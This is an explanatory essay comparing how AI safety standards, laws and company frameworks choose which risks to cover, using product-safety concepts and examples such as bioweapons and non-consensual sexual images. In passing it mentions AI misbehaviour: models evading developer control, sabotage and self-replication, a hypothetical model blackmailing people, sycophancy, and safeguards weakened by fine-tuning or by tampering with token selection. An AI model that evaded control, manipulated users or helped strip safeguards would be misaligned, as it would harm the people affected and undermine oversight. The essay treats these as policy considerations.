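# How many kinds of risk AI safety standards should cover

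## What a safety standard is and what it means to cover a risk

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks, from writing software to answering questions about an illness. A safety standard is a document of agreed rules or criteria for keeping a product's risks acceptable. Standards bodies, governments and AI companies have begun to write such documents for foundation models, but they disagree about how many kinds of risk to cover. Many rules for the most capable models (frontier models) cover only a short list of severe hazards, usually chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, and loss of control over the model. Other documents also cover discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to users' mental health, and sexual images made without consent. Under a middle position, developers would look for risks of every kind but face strict limits for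 only a few.

Comparing these positions requires some idea of what it means for a standard to "cover" a risk. Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety, where people who write standards for toys or medical devices have long had to decide how many kinds of risk to include.

### Who writes standards

A standard is a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use so as to bring order to some activity. This paraphrases the definition in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, *Standardization and related activities* (2004), usually cited as Guide 2, which Roberts and Ziosi use in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with standards experts. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, are two such recognised bodies. Their members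 are national standards bodies, and technical committees draft the standards. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. Consensus is a demanding condition because ISO/IEC procedures require a committee to resolve substantial objections. Revision is also slow. ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025).

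In debates about AI, people often use "standard" to include documents that do the same job without going through this procedure. A code of practice sets out how firms can meet some duty, and a public authority usually convenes the drafting. The main example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A government agency can also publish official guidance on its own authority, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did with its AI Risk Management Framework. A company safety framework is an AI company's own published policy for managing severe risks from its models, and the company can rewrite it alone. In practice, these documents overlap with formal standards, which Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave as one reason few firms adopt the formal ones.

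### How a voluntary document gains force

A standard is voluntary unless something else, such as a law, makes it mandatory, as happened with toys in the United States. Inez Tenenbaum recalled, while chairing the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), that only a handful of US toy requirements were mandatory until February 2009, such as those on lead paint and small parts. Almost all the others were in a voluntary standard called ASTM F963. A 2008 statute made F963 mandatory, in whichever version the CPSC has most recently accepted, and since 2012 most makers and importers have also had to get their toys independently tested.

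The EU takes a less direct route. Its product laws state essential requirements in general terms, and for toys, as the European Commission explains, CEN and CENELEC work out the technical detail. Under Article 15 of the new toy law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), a toy that conforms to the published standards is presumed to meet the essential requirements, but only to the extent that the standards cover them. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the same kind of presumption. If a standard leaves out a hazard, the maker gets no presumption for that hazard and has to show compliance some other way.

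Buyers can also give a standard force through contracts. A large firm may require its suppliers to be certified, and Roberts and Ziosi note that this has changed suppliers' behaviour in several sectors. They expect a weaker effect in AI, because the customers for a single model are scattered across industries and few of them dominate. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure by encouraging countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. In a negligence case, a judge may treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful maker would have done, although a maker who followed it can still lose.

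### Hazard, harm and risk

The main definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which tells committees how to write safety into standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, though no product is free of all risk. What counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society.

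If a toy has a small, strong magnet inside, the magnet is the hazard. The harm is a perforated intestine, which a child can suffer after swallowing the magnet. The probability of that harm depends on how many children play with the toy, how often the magnet comes loose and a child swallows it, and whether anyone could step in before the injury. If the magnet almost never comes loose, the risk can be small even though the harm is severe.

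ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard ISO 31000, defines risk differently, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk. The standard gives the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value".

The choice between these definitions affects which harms count. Suppose a hiring tool built on a foundation model ranks women below equally qualified men. This is hard to count as harm under Guide 51, because nobody is injured and neither property nor the environment is damaged; one would have to argue that rejection damaged the applicants' health. Under ISO 31000, the same fault counts if it threatens one of the company's objectives, such as obeying discrimination law. Damage to a user's mental health fits Guide 51 more easily, since the definition does not restrict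 "health" to the body. That definition has also changed since the guide's first edition (ISO/IEC), which referred to physical injury and damage to health or property. The current text drops the word "physical" and adds the environment.

ISO 31000 is narrower than Guide 51 in one respect, because it considers risk in terms of the organisation's objectives. An injury to strangers that threatened none of those objectives would not count, however bad it was, whereas it would count under Guide 51. Under ISO 31000, organisations should also involve the people their decisions affect, which reduces this difference somewhat. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) borrows its structure from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for content, on the ground that protecting human life and physical integrity comes first. That priority seems right for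 biological weapons, but it also decides much of how a standard will treat discrimination and privacy before anyone has listed the risks to cover.

### The steps of risk management

Most standards describe the same sequence in different terms, beginning with scope and criteria. The organisation states what the product is for, who will use it and where its own responsibility stops. ISO/IEC Guide 51 adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour, such as a toddler chewing a toy meant for an older child. The organisation also sets an acceptance criterion, the rule for how much of a given risk is tolerable. Some industries express it as a number, but AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards and stand in for a direct estimate of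 risk.

The next step is risk identification, the search for what could go wrong, before anyone estimates how likely or how bad it is. This step is decisive for the breadth of a standard, because a risk that nobody identifies will not be analysed or limited later. Accident records help, but Guide 51 warns that a short or empty record does not necessarily mean a low risk. In their 2025 comparison of international standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, Ziosi and colleagues found that the standards set out a procedure for finding risks without specifying which ones, while the company frameworks typically start from a preset list of catastrophic risks. Meta's framework also provides for workshops with outside experts to look for new risks.

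Analysis then estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk, and evaluation compares the estimate with the acceptance criterion. AI developers use "evaluation" differently, to mean tests of what a model can do. In risk management, those tests are part of analysis, and a test score alone does not show how likely or severe a harm would be.

Mitigation reduces any risk that fails the comparison. Under Guide 51, a maker should first change the design, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings, since guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. For the toy with the magnet, that means leaving the magnet out if possible, enclosing it securely if not, and printing a label last. The maker then estimates the remaining risk and repeats the process until that risk is tolerable.

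Guide 51 describes the choice of who carries out these steps as the critical issue for people drafting a standard. The committee can assess specific hazards itself and write the results into the text, but only for hazards it already knows. Otherwise, it can leave the assessment to the standard's users, such as manufacturers, who then deal with whatever hazards they identify. This allows for a wider search, but the result depends on how hard each user looks.

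### Four depths of coverage

A standard can "cover" a risk and still do very little about it. It helps to separate four depths, which a noisy toy illustrates.

| Depth | What the standard does | A noisy toy |
|---|---|---|
| Name the risk | Puts it on a list | Hearing damage appears among the hazards of toys |
| Require assessment | Obliges the maker to judge the risk, by a method the maker chooses | The maker records how loud the toy is and whether that is acceptable |
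| Prescribe a test | Fixes how to measure | A laboratory measures the sound at a set distance |
| Set a limit | Fixes which result fails | A toy above a stated sound level may not go on sale |

The more deeply a standard covers a risk, the less discretion the manufacturer has and the more the standard's drafters need to know. Guide 51 allows for all of these depths of coverage. It suggests an annex of known hazards, allows for assessment by the manufacturer, calls for methods of verification, and advises drafters to state requirements as measurable values, such as a stopping distance for a machine travelling at 20 km/h.

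The European Union toy regulation entered into force in January 2026 and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), will largely apply from August 2030. It covers some hazards in more detail than others. It mentions hazards from artificial intelligence in toys but sets no specific requirements for them and refers makers to the AI Act. For digitally connected toys, the maker's safety assessment should cover risks to mental health where appropriate, but the recitals that explain this duty set no numerical limit. The regulation does set maximum values for noise. Because the science on how toy sounds affect children is imprecise, the legislators used a workplace benchmark, under which a toy should not expose a child to more noise than would oblige an employer to protect its staff. The strictest limits are for lead, mercury and a few other toxic substances, and are set at half the level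 that the relevant scientific body considers safe.

A standard can list many risks but treat some of them thinly, or list few and treat them in depth, so counting the risks reveals little unless one also asks how far the standard goes with each. F963 covers many toy hazards, but CPSC's *Mandatory Toy Safety Standards* records that the 2023 edition contained no specific performance requirements for neck floats, the inflatable rings that hold a baby's head above water, and that the US regulator had to write its own. A standard that contained only the EU's limits for toxic metals would be strict about lead but would do nothing to prevent choking.

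A single document does not have to cover every hazard. Guide 51 recommends that a specialised standard keep to its own subject and refer to wider standards for the rest, much as the toy regulation leaves privacy and cybersecurity to other laws. This works only if the other document exists and covers the hazard properly. The toy regulation also includes a general safety requirement for hazards that no specific rule covers, because new toys may pose unforeseen dangers.

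### Why foundation models strain this machinery

All of this depends on the product having a purpose. The toy regulation applies to things designed or intended for play by children under 14, so a committee can work out who the users are, how they will behave and which injuries to expect. The same foundation model, by contrast, may draft contracts, tutor teenagers and help an intruder probe a computer network. The companies' frameworks concern models that by design have no single context of application, and Ziosi and colleagues observed in 2025 that it remains uncertain how the frameworks should set scope and context. Considering foreseeable misuse does not narrow the scope much either. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 paper describes methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems as immature, partly because what a system can do depends on the user's prompts and on the tools and other software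 around it.

The other difficulty is that many products are built on the same model. A downstream developer is a firm that builds a product on a foundation model made by someone else. It may also retrain the model for its own purposes, which blurs the line between making a model and using one. Flaws in the model carry over into the products. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of bias that a model learns from its training data, which recurs in the systems built on it and so does harm well beyond any one company's recruitment software. This is a reason to look for harms in the model itself, where one correction could help every product built on it.

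Whether a flaw in a model hurts anyone often depends on the product that uses it. A biased model does more damage when it sorts job applications than when it suggests recipes. The downstream developer knows the product's users and purpose but may have little access to the model's training data, while the model's developer usually knows the training data but may know little about the product's users and purpose. Contracts between them and monitoring after release can supply some of the missing information. Even so, the 2026 paper finds no standardised way to list which components depend on which, or to divide responsibility where one firm's component meets another's, and it warns of blind spots at those points.

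## Which risks existing standards and rules cover

The documents that now apply to foundation models cover very different sets of risks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), voluntary US guidance on generative AI (AI 600-1), has one of the broader lists. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is much narrower and binds developers of the most capable models. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). China's industry standard YD/T 7173-2026 took effect on 1 November 2026 and applies to organisations that develop or use AI systems. Song (宋, 2026) outlined its contents for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*.

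AI companies also have their own lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's general approach to severe risks. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and EU law. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Document | Kinds of risk | Depth of coverage |
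|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI 600-1 | Twelve, from weapons to bias, privacy and environmental impacts | Names and describes each; suggests voluntary actions |
| Song, on YD/T 7173-2026 | Eight dimensions, including reliability, fairness and privacy | Requires organisations to analyse and grade the risks they find |
| AGORA, SB 53 | Mass harm through weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control | Requires assessment against thresholds that the developer defines |
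| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Tests against capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Four: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Three tiers of capability for each, except manipulation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Tests against "critical capability levels" |
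| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | Assessment against capability thresholds |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The middle column counts different kinds of things. NIST lists harms and some of their causes, the Chinese standard lists qualities a system should have, SB 53 describes things a model might do, and the companies mostly describe a model's capabilities.

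### Broad lists and uneven depth

NIST lists its twelve risks alphabetically, so the order is not a ranking. They are CBRN information; confabulation (confident false statements); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias; "human-AI configuration", which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and risks from components that other firms supply.

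NIST AI 600-1 does not list loss of control, which shorter lists usually include. This is probably because NIST included only risks that had an empirical evidence base in July 2024 and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. A broad list can therefore omit a risk that a narrow one includes. A developer following the list would consider carbon emissions and copyright, but would not be directed to consider whether people could still shut the model down. One of NIST's suggested actions is to establish protocols for deactivating a system when necessary, but NIST places it under information security and supply chains.

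Tech Policy Press counted more than 200 suggested actions in NIST's guidance. The guidance covers some of its twelve risks in much more depth than others. For CBRN and cyberattack, NIST suggests that organisations write a test plan before they develop highly capable models. It also suggests that they set minimum thresholds for risks such as CBRN information, confabulation and violent content when deciding whether to release a system, but each organisation chooses its own. NIST acknowledges that there is no agreed way to estimate environmental impacts. The guidance is voluntary, so a company can ignore any of it. NIST wrote it under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025.

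The Chinese standard requires more of its users. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology drafted it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies, and the industry ministry approved it in July 2026. As Song describes it, a system must be able to control risk in eight respects: reliability, controllability, safety, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy and accountability. Organisations work from a checklist that gives several sources of risk under each category and matches them to controls. Under the safety of application services, for example, the checklist includes failing to tell people what a model can and cannot do, and processing personal information without consent.

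Departments that develop or use the system must then analyse each identified risk and grade it as severe, high, medium or low. Unacceptable risks become "hidden dangers", a term from Chinese industrial safety, which have three grades of their own. Song's examples of severity concern losses to organisations. A small financial loss or limited damage to reputation is a low risk, while a halt to key business, a leak of critical data or a collapse of reputation is a severe one. If these examples are typical, harm to one private person could be hard to place on the scale, as it could be under ISO 31000, unless it also caused an organisation financial or reputational loss.

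China also has an older list that is both broad and detailed. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a study of government and company policies, describes China's Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, which name 31 risks in training data and output that companies must mitigate, including gender discrimination and the promotion of ethnic hatred. The Chinese document also sets minimum requirements for the test data and the level of risk acceptable for release. A broad list can therefore include tests and limits, at least for harmful text. But breadth can also be dangerous, and the study makes clear that Chinese regulators impose censorship when they force companies to avoid some risks, such as "subverting state power".

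### SB 53's numerical definition

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold for deaths and injuries at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

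The numbers are only half of the definition, though. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, had a person done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

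A disaster that meets the numerical test in a way that is not on the list does not count. Suppose a model gives the same wrong dosage advice to a hospital group and 60 patients die. The death toll is above 50, but giving bad medical advice is not on the list. The cyberattack clause covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful supervision, so it would seem to exclude an attack in which a criminal directs each step with a model's help. The definition also excludes information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

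SB 53 uses the figure of 50 deaths to define which risks a developer must consider, not to limit how much risk is acceptable. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define thresholds, assess catastrophic risk, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. The Act requires them to assess risk but lets them choose both the test and the limit. It does not set the thresholds or state how probable a catastrophe must be before a developer has to hold a model back.

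The reporting duties cover slightly more than the definition does. Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, including a loss of control that injures a single person. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### How companies have changed their lists

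OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and kept three tracked categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

The new version also set criteria for choosing categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because propaganda is old, its effects build up slowly, and researchers find it hard to isolate one model's contribution. OpenAI moved the problem to other policies: its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying,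 and its investigations of misuse.

According to Fortune (2025), experts disagreed about the revision. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to new threats such as models that replicate themselves, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had earlier promised not to release any model above "medium risk". OpenAI had therefore changed its limit on releases as well as its list of risks, which a comparison of the categories alone would not show.

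Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a capability level for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people and how to evaluate this. Within about five months, two leading developers had reached opposite conclusions about whether to test a model for this ability before release.

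EU law led OpenAI to put harmful manipulation back on its list of risks in May 2026, but it has not yet changed much about how the company handles that risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the four categories that the EU's Code of Practice specifies, including harmful manipulation. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it. The company still believes that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than testing beforehand, which is close to its position in 2025.

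OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks, and the newer document as applying that framework to specific legal duties. A reader checking whether OpenAI covers manipulation will therefore get a different answer from each document.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the older document after its Astra model came close to the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. On 1 September OpenAI, still applying the existing framework, announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold.

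Anthropic's list of risks has stayed short, but its contents have changed. In 2025 its policy set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and listed cyberattacks for further study without a threshold. The February 2026 revision separated help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones, and added sabotage by the models. Companies that favor a short list still differ somewhat on what it should include.

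### What companies forbid their users to do

Most AI companies recognise more harms than their safety frameworks list. Their terms of use contain a second, much longer list, of things users may not do with a model. *AIR 2024* drew on these terms, collecting 16 company policies from nine developers, along with eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China. The researchers went through the policies line by line, extracted every risk explicitly mentioned, and formed categories by grouping similar risks. They did this by hand to avoid errors that a language model might introduce.

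The result has four levels: 4 broad classes, 16 groups, 45 categories and 314 detailed risks. The study covered conduct that companies prohibit, which is easier to compare with legal prohibitions. It left out company safety frameworks, since those guide a company's own decision to release a model.

The company policies had only four of the 45 categories in common: unauthorised privacy violations, types of sensitive data, harassment, and a residual category for other crimes. They agreed even less on the details. The researchers divided harassment into 11 kinds, such as bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company named more than six. No company's policy mentioned the disempowerment of workers, though the 2023 US executive order did.

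Government rules overlapped only slightly more. According to *AIR 2024*, the EU, the United States and China shared seven categories, although the study's text names ten, including automated decision-making, privacy and discrimination. The EU's rules touched on 23 categories, counting the recitals (non-binding passages that explain a law's aims), but the AI Act's mandatory requirements covered only seven. The study concluded that company policies as a whole covered more risks than government rules. This compares only the risks that the documents name, and a ban in the terms of use does not show that the company tests for the harm or stops it.

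Other researchers have collected risks without tying them to any policy. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 categories, bringing the total to over 1,700 coded risks. The repository combines other people's lists, so many entries describe much the same danger in different words.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is far more selective. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and divides these into eight:

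- malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks;
- malfunctions: reliability problems and loss of control;
- systemic risks: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

"Systemic" here refers to effects on society as a whole, which is broader than its meaning in the EU AI Act. Neither catalogue is binding. Someone drafting a standard can use them when identifying risks, to check for any the draft has missed.

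### Two harms followed through the lists

Two examples illustrate these differences. Help with a biological weapon is the standard example of a severe, rare hazard. Sexual images made without the consent of the person they show harm one person or a few in each case, but there can be a great many cases.

| Document | Help with a biological weapon | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
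| NIST, AI 600-1 | Named; suggested test plan and release threshold | Named; suggested policies and mechanisms to prevent them |
| Song, on YD/T 7173-2026 | General duty to reduce harmful output | General duty to reduce harmful output |
| AGORA, SB 53 | Named; assessment required if the harm is large enough | Outside the definition |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks | Named, assessed and tested; thresholds trigger safeguards | Not a category |
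| *AIR 2024*, company terms of use | Within a category for weapons | Specified by one company |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Named | Named, under AI-generated content and crime |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers biological weapons in detail, sorting models into three tiers. A model in the first tier offers little advantage over a search engine, or a minor one to experts. A model reaches the second tier if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can, once connected to the right equipment, carry out the whole process of making a biological agent without human intervention.

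To judge which tier applies, OpenAI first tests the model on tasks that should serve as proxies for the dangerous ability. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so the company also considers evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators. If the remaining risk is above what OpenAI considers acceptable, it does not release the model without further safeguards. This is a limit, but OpenAI both sets it and judges whether a model has met it.

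OpenAI compares what people can do with a model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021. SB 53 similarly disregards information only if it is available from sources other than foundation models. Under either rule, a developer cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's model already gives the same help.

These frameworks contain nothing comparable for sexual images. Under SB 53, for example, if someone used a model to make fake nude pictures of 200 students, a lawyer would first have to argue that the students' distress was a "serious injury". Even if that argument succeeded, making such pictures is not among the kinds of conduct the law lists. The closest listed conduct is extortion, which would cover a model that blackmailed people with the pictures without human supervision, but a single incident would still have to seriously injure more than 50 people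 or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

NIST names the harm and warns that such images disproportionately affect women and sexual minorities and can lead to worse mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts. It also noted in 2024 that services for making them had grown from niche forums into automated businesses. Its suggested actions include establishing policies and mechanisms that prevent systems from generating these images, as well as sexual images of children, and asking affected communities which uses they find unacceptable. NIST does not set a failure rate above which an organisation should withhold a system, either for these images or for biological weapons.

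At least 12 of the 13 sets of terms of use that *AIR 2024* examined dealt in detail with child sexual abuse, but only Stability AI's specified non-consensual nudity. *AIR 2024* suggests that this is because Stability is a leading maker of image generators, while firms that produce only text have less reason to mention the problem. That explanation is weaker now that general-purpose models can generate images. The count may exaggerate the difference, since a company can forbid such images under a broader ban on harassment or illegal content, although a broad ban gives testers and victims little specific wording to hold the company to.

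### Why the counts are hard to compare

The number of risks on a list depends heavily on how finely the categories are divided. *AIR 2024* lists 4, 16, 45 or 314 risks, depending on the level of detail. It reaches 60 discrimination risks by combining every type of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and pregnancy. The same method produces 72 privacy risks. Together these make up 132 of the 314 risks, or 42 percent. Pairing each pathogen with each step of production could have made the bioweapons part of the list just as long.

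How much policies agree also depends on how finely the risks are divided. Two policies that both prohibit harassment agree at the level of the 45 categories but may share none of the more specific categories at the level below. A study that used coarse categories would find consensus where *AIR 2024* found little.

Lists of the same length can cover different risks. The industry benchmark AILuminate and NIST's guidance each have twelve categories, but only NIST's include environmental impacts. A risk can also belong to more than one group. When NIST sorted its twelve risks into technical failures, misuse and effects on society, it put data privacy in all three groups.

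A single category may also contain risks that a company treats very differently. OpenAI counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as one category, but it builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and it is still working out how nuclear and radiological harm might occur. Listing the four hazards separately could raise OpenAI's count from four categories to seven without making anyone safer.

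## The case for covering many kinds of risk

The length of a list of risks proves little, so supporters of broad standards need other reasons for adding to it. They have six main ones. Some show only that developers should name or assess a risk, while a few also justify limiting it. Setting a limit requires deciding how much of a harm is tolerable, which is much harder than adding the harm to a list.

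Much of the case began as a complaint that policymakers were neglecting present harms. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argued that the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process had concentrated on speculative catastrophes while evidence of present harm grew. It reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms it found into 14 categories, grouped by whether they affect individuals, society or the biosphere. A review like this shows what researchers were worried about, but not how common or serious each harm is, or whether a safety standard is the right place to deal with it.

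### One model beneath many products

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of voluntary guidance known as AI 800-1, states that products built on a foundation model can inherit its flaws and that the model's developer can often correct a flaw before anyone builds on it. This suggests that some problems are easiest to fix in the model itself, and that a few may be practical to fix only there. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), a US privacy group's response to the first draft, points out that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a model once they have trained it. A firm that only rents access to the model is even less able to do so.

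Suppose a developer trains an image generator on a collection that includes intimate pictures posted without consent, and 40 firms then build apps on it. The developer could have removed the known pictures once, before training. The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) lists this as an example safeguard. If the developer did not remove them, each of the 40 firms needs its own filter, and some of the filters will be poor. This reasoning applies to bias and leaks of personal data as much as to weapons, because it does not depend on how severe the harm is.

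The best objection to this argument comes from two US non-profits that themselves favour breadth, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the research institute Data & Society. In joint comments on the first draft, they wrote that risk assessments of a foundation model often fail to predict the risks of the finished application. One reason is that a measure can stop being informative when the use changes. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be a reasonable sign of manipulative ability in a general chatbot, but it is of little use in assessing an app that sets reminders. The two groups cite 2021 research by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who found that measures of bias within a language model did not correlate with bias in its applications.

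The other reason is that downstream developers change the model. Further training can undo its safeguards even when the new training data look harmless, and some common ways of prompting can weaken them too. A limit on bias in the model itself could therefore block a model that would do no harm in use, or allow one that later discriminates.

CDT and Data & Society conclude that developers should tell downstream firms how fragile the safeguards are and how far the original tests apply, and should point them to tools for running their own tests. They cite Meta and Google, which have published such tools with their open models. This reply supports naming many risks at the level of the model and passing on what the developer finds, but setting a limit at that level only for flaws that do much the same damage in any product.

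The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) suggest a similar division, between predictable risks and those that depend on context. A model that recites real people's medical records is a problem almost anywhere, so a limit on the model makes sense. Whether a model ranks job applicants fairly depends on the recruitment product, so a fairness limit is better placed on the product.

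### How one risk changes another

The dispute over AI 800-1 was about its scope. The first draft, published in July 2024, covered deliberate misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, deception, and sexual images of children or of real people who had not consented. This was already broader than most short lists of risks. But NIST left out bias, discrimination and hallucination (false output presented as fact), and referred developers to its other guidance on them.

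CDT and Data & Society objected that this would weaken the management of misuse itself. They argued in part that people can misuse a model to discriminate. They cited an experiment in which researchers interfered with how a model selects its next word and got it to respond to malicious requests, such as one for a video game that rewards violence against minorities. They also feared that developers would read the exclusion as a sign that such misuse was less of a priority.

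Developers who ignore the harms a standard excludes cannot manage the listed ones well. For example, automated filters for training data often remove images of LGBTQ+ people at a higher rate than images of others. LGBTQ+ people are also disproportionately the targets of fake sexual images, so a tool for detecting those images could fail some of the people who most need it if it had a similar weakness.

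A detector's average score can hide poor performance on one group. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 fake images, 100 of which show members of a minority. If the detector catches 95 percent of the other 900 but only half of those 100, its overall score is still above 90 percent. The developer has to break down the results by group to see the problem, so testing for misuse in this case includes testing for bias.

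EPIC went further and argued that bias risks are misuse risks. One of its examples is an attacker who destabilises markets by introducing a bias into models used for financial services. This is less persuasive, because such an attack is a form of tampering, and a security standard could cover it without addressing discrimination against ordinary borrowers.

The obvious defence of NIST is that a single document cannot cover everything. CDT and Data & Society themselves acknowledged that a cyberattack and a fake nude picture harm people in different ways and call for different experts. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, raised a related worry. It wanted NIST to recognise how limited the measurement of misuse risk still was, and to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. A broader document could easily contain more of these aspirational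 practices than a narrow one.

In its second draft, released in January 2025, NIST no longer singled out bias, discrimination and hallucination. It said instead that the document did not address all important risks, and that parts of it might help with the others. CDT (2025) called this draft a marked improvement and agreed that it would be impractical for one document to cover every type of risk, but insisted that the omissions should not deter developers from managing the other risks. It also noted that the recommended steps, such as anticipating harms, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, are useful well beyond misuse.

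That last point suggests that covering more risks takes somewhat less extra work, since a developer can reuse the procedure even though each harm needs its own tests. The original objection still supports a fairly modest conclusion, that people managing misuse should check whether bias or false output changes who gets hurt, or whether a safeguard works for everyone. This is a good reason to require assessment of how risks interact, and sometimes reporting of test results by group, but it does not by itself justify a general limit on discrimination.

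### Small harms that accumulate

One argument for covering small harms is that they can add up to a large one. California's SB 53 sets its thresholds for deaths and damage per incident. If criminals used cloned voices to defraud 1.5 million people of $1,000 each, the total loss would be $1.5 billion. That is above the Act's threshold for property damage, but no single incident would come close to it.

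Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that what people usually call the ethical or social risks of AI could together cause an existential catastrophe, one that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. These risks include manipulation, misinformation, discrimination, surveillance and the displacement of workers. Under her accumulative hypothesis, a series of such disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Most discussion instead assumes what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which AI causes the catastrophe through a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

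For example, after years of voice fraud and fabricated reports, people might distrust both calls from their bank and the news. Then an ordinary cyberattack cuts off a region's electricity. In a society with more trust, most people would follow official instructions and wait for the repair. Here, many people don't believe the instructions and rush to withdraw their money, so the trouble spreads from the grid to the banks and to whatever depends on them. A list of risks that included only large cyberattacks might have missed both this modest attack and the fraud and fabricated reports that made it dangerous.

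The argument assumes that social and economic systems depend on one another, that AI will damage them faster than people can repair them, and that beyond some point they will not recover. The first assumption is easy to accept. The other two are much less certain because societies also adapt. For example, banks introduce new checks, and people learn to hang up and call back. Kasirzadeh describes a possible causal path but does not estimate how probable it is.

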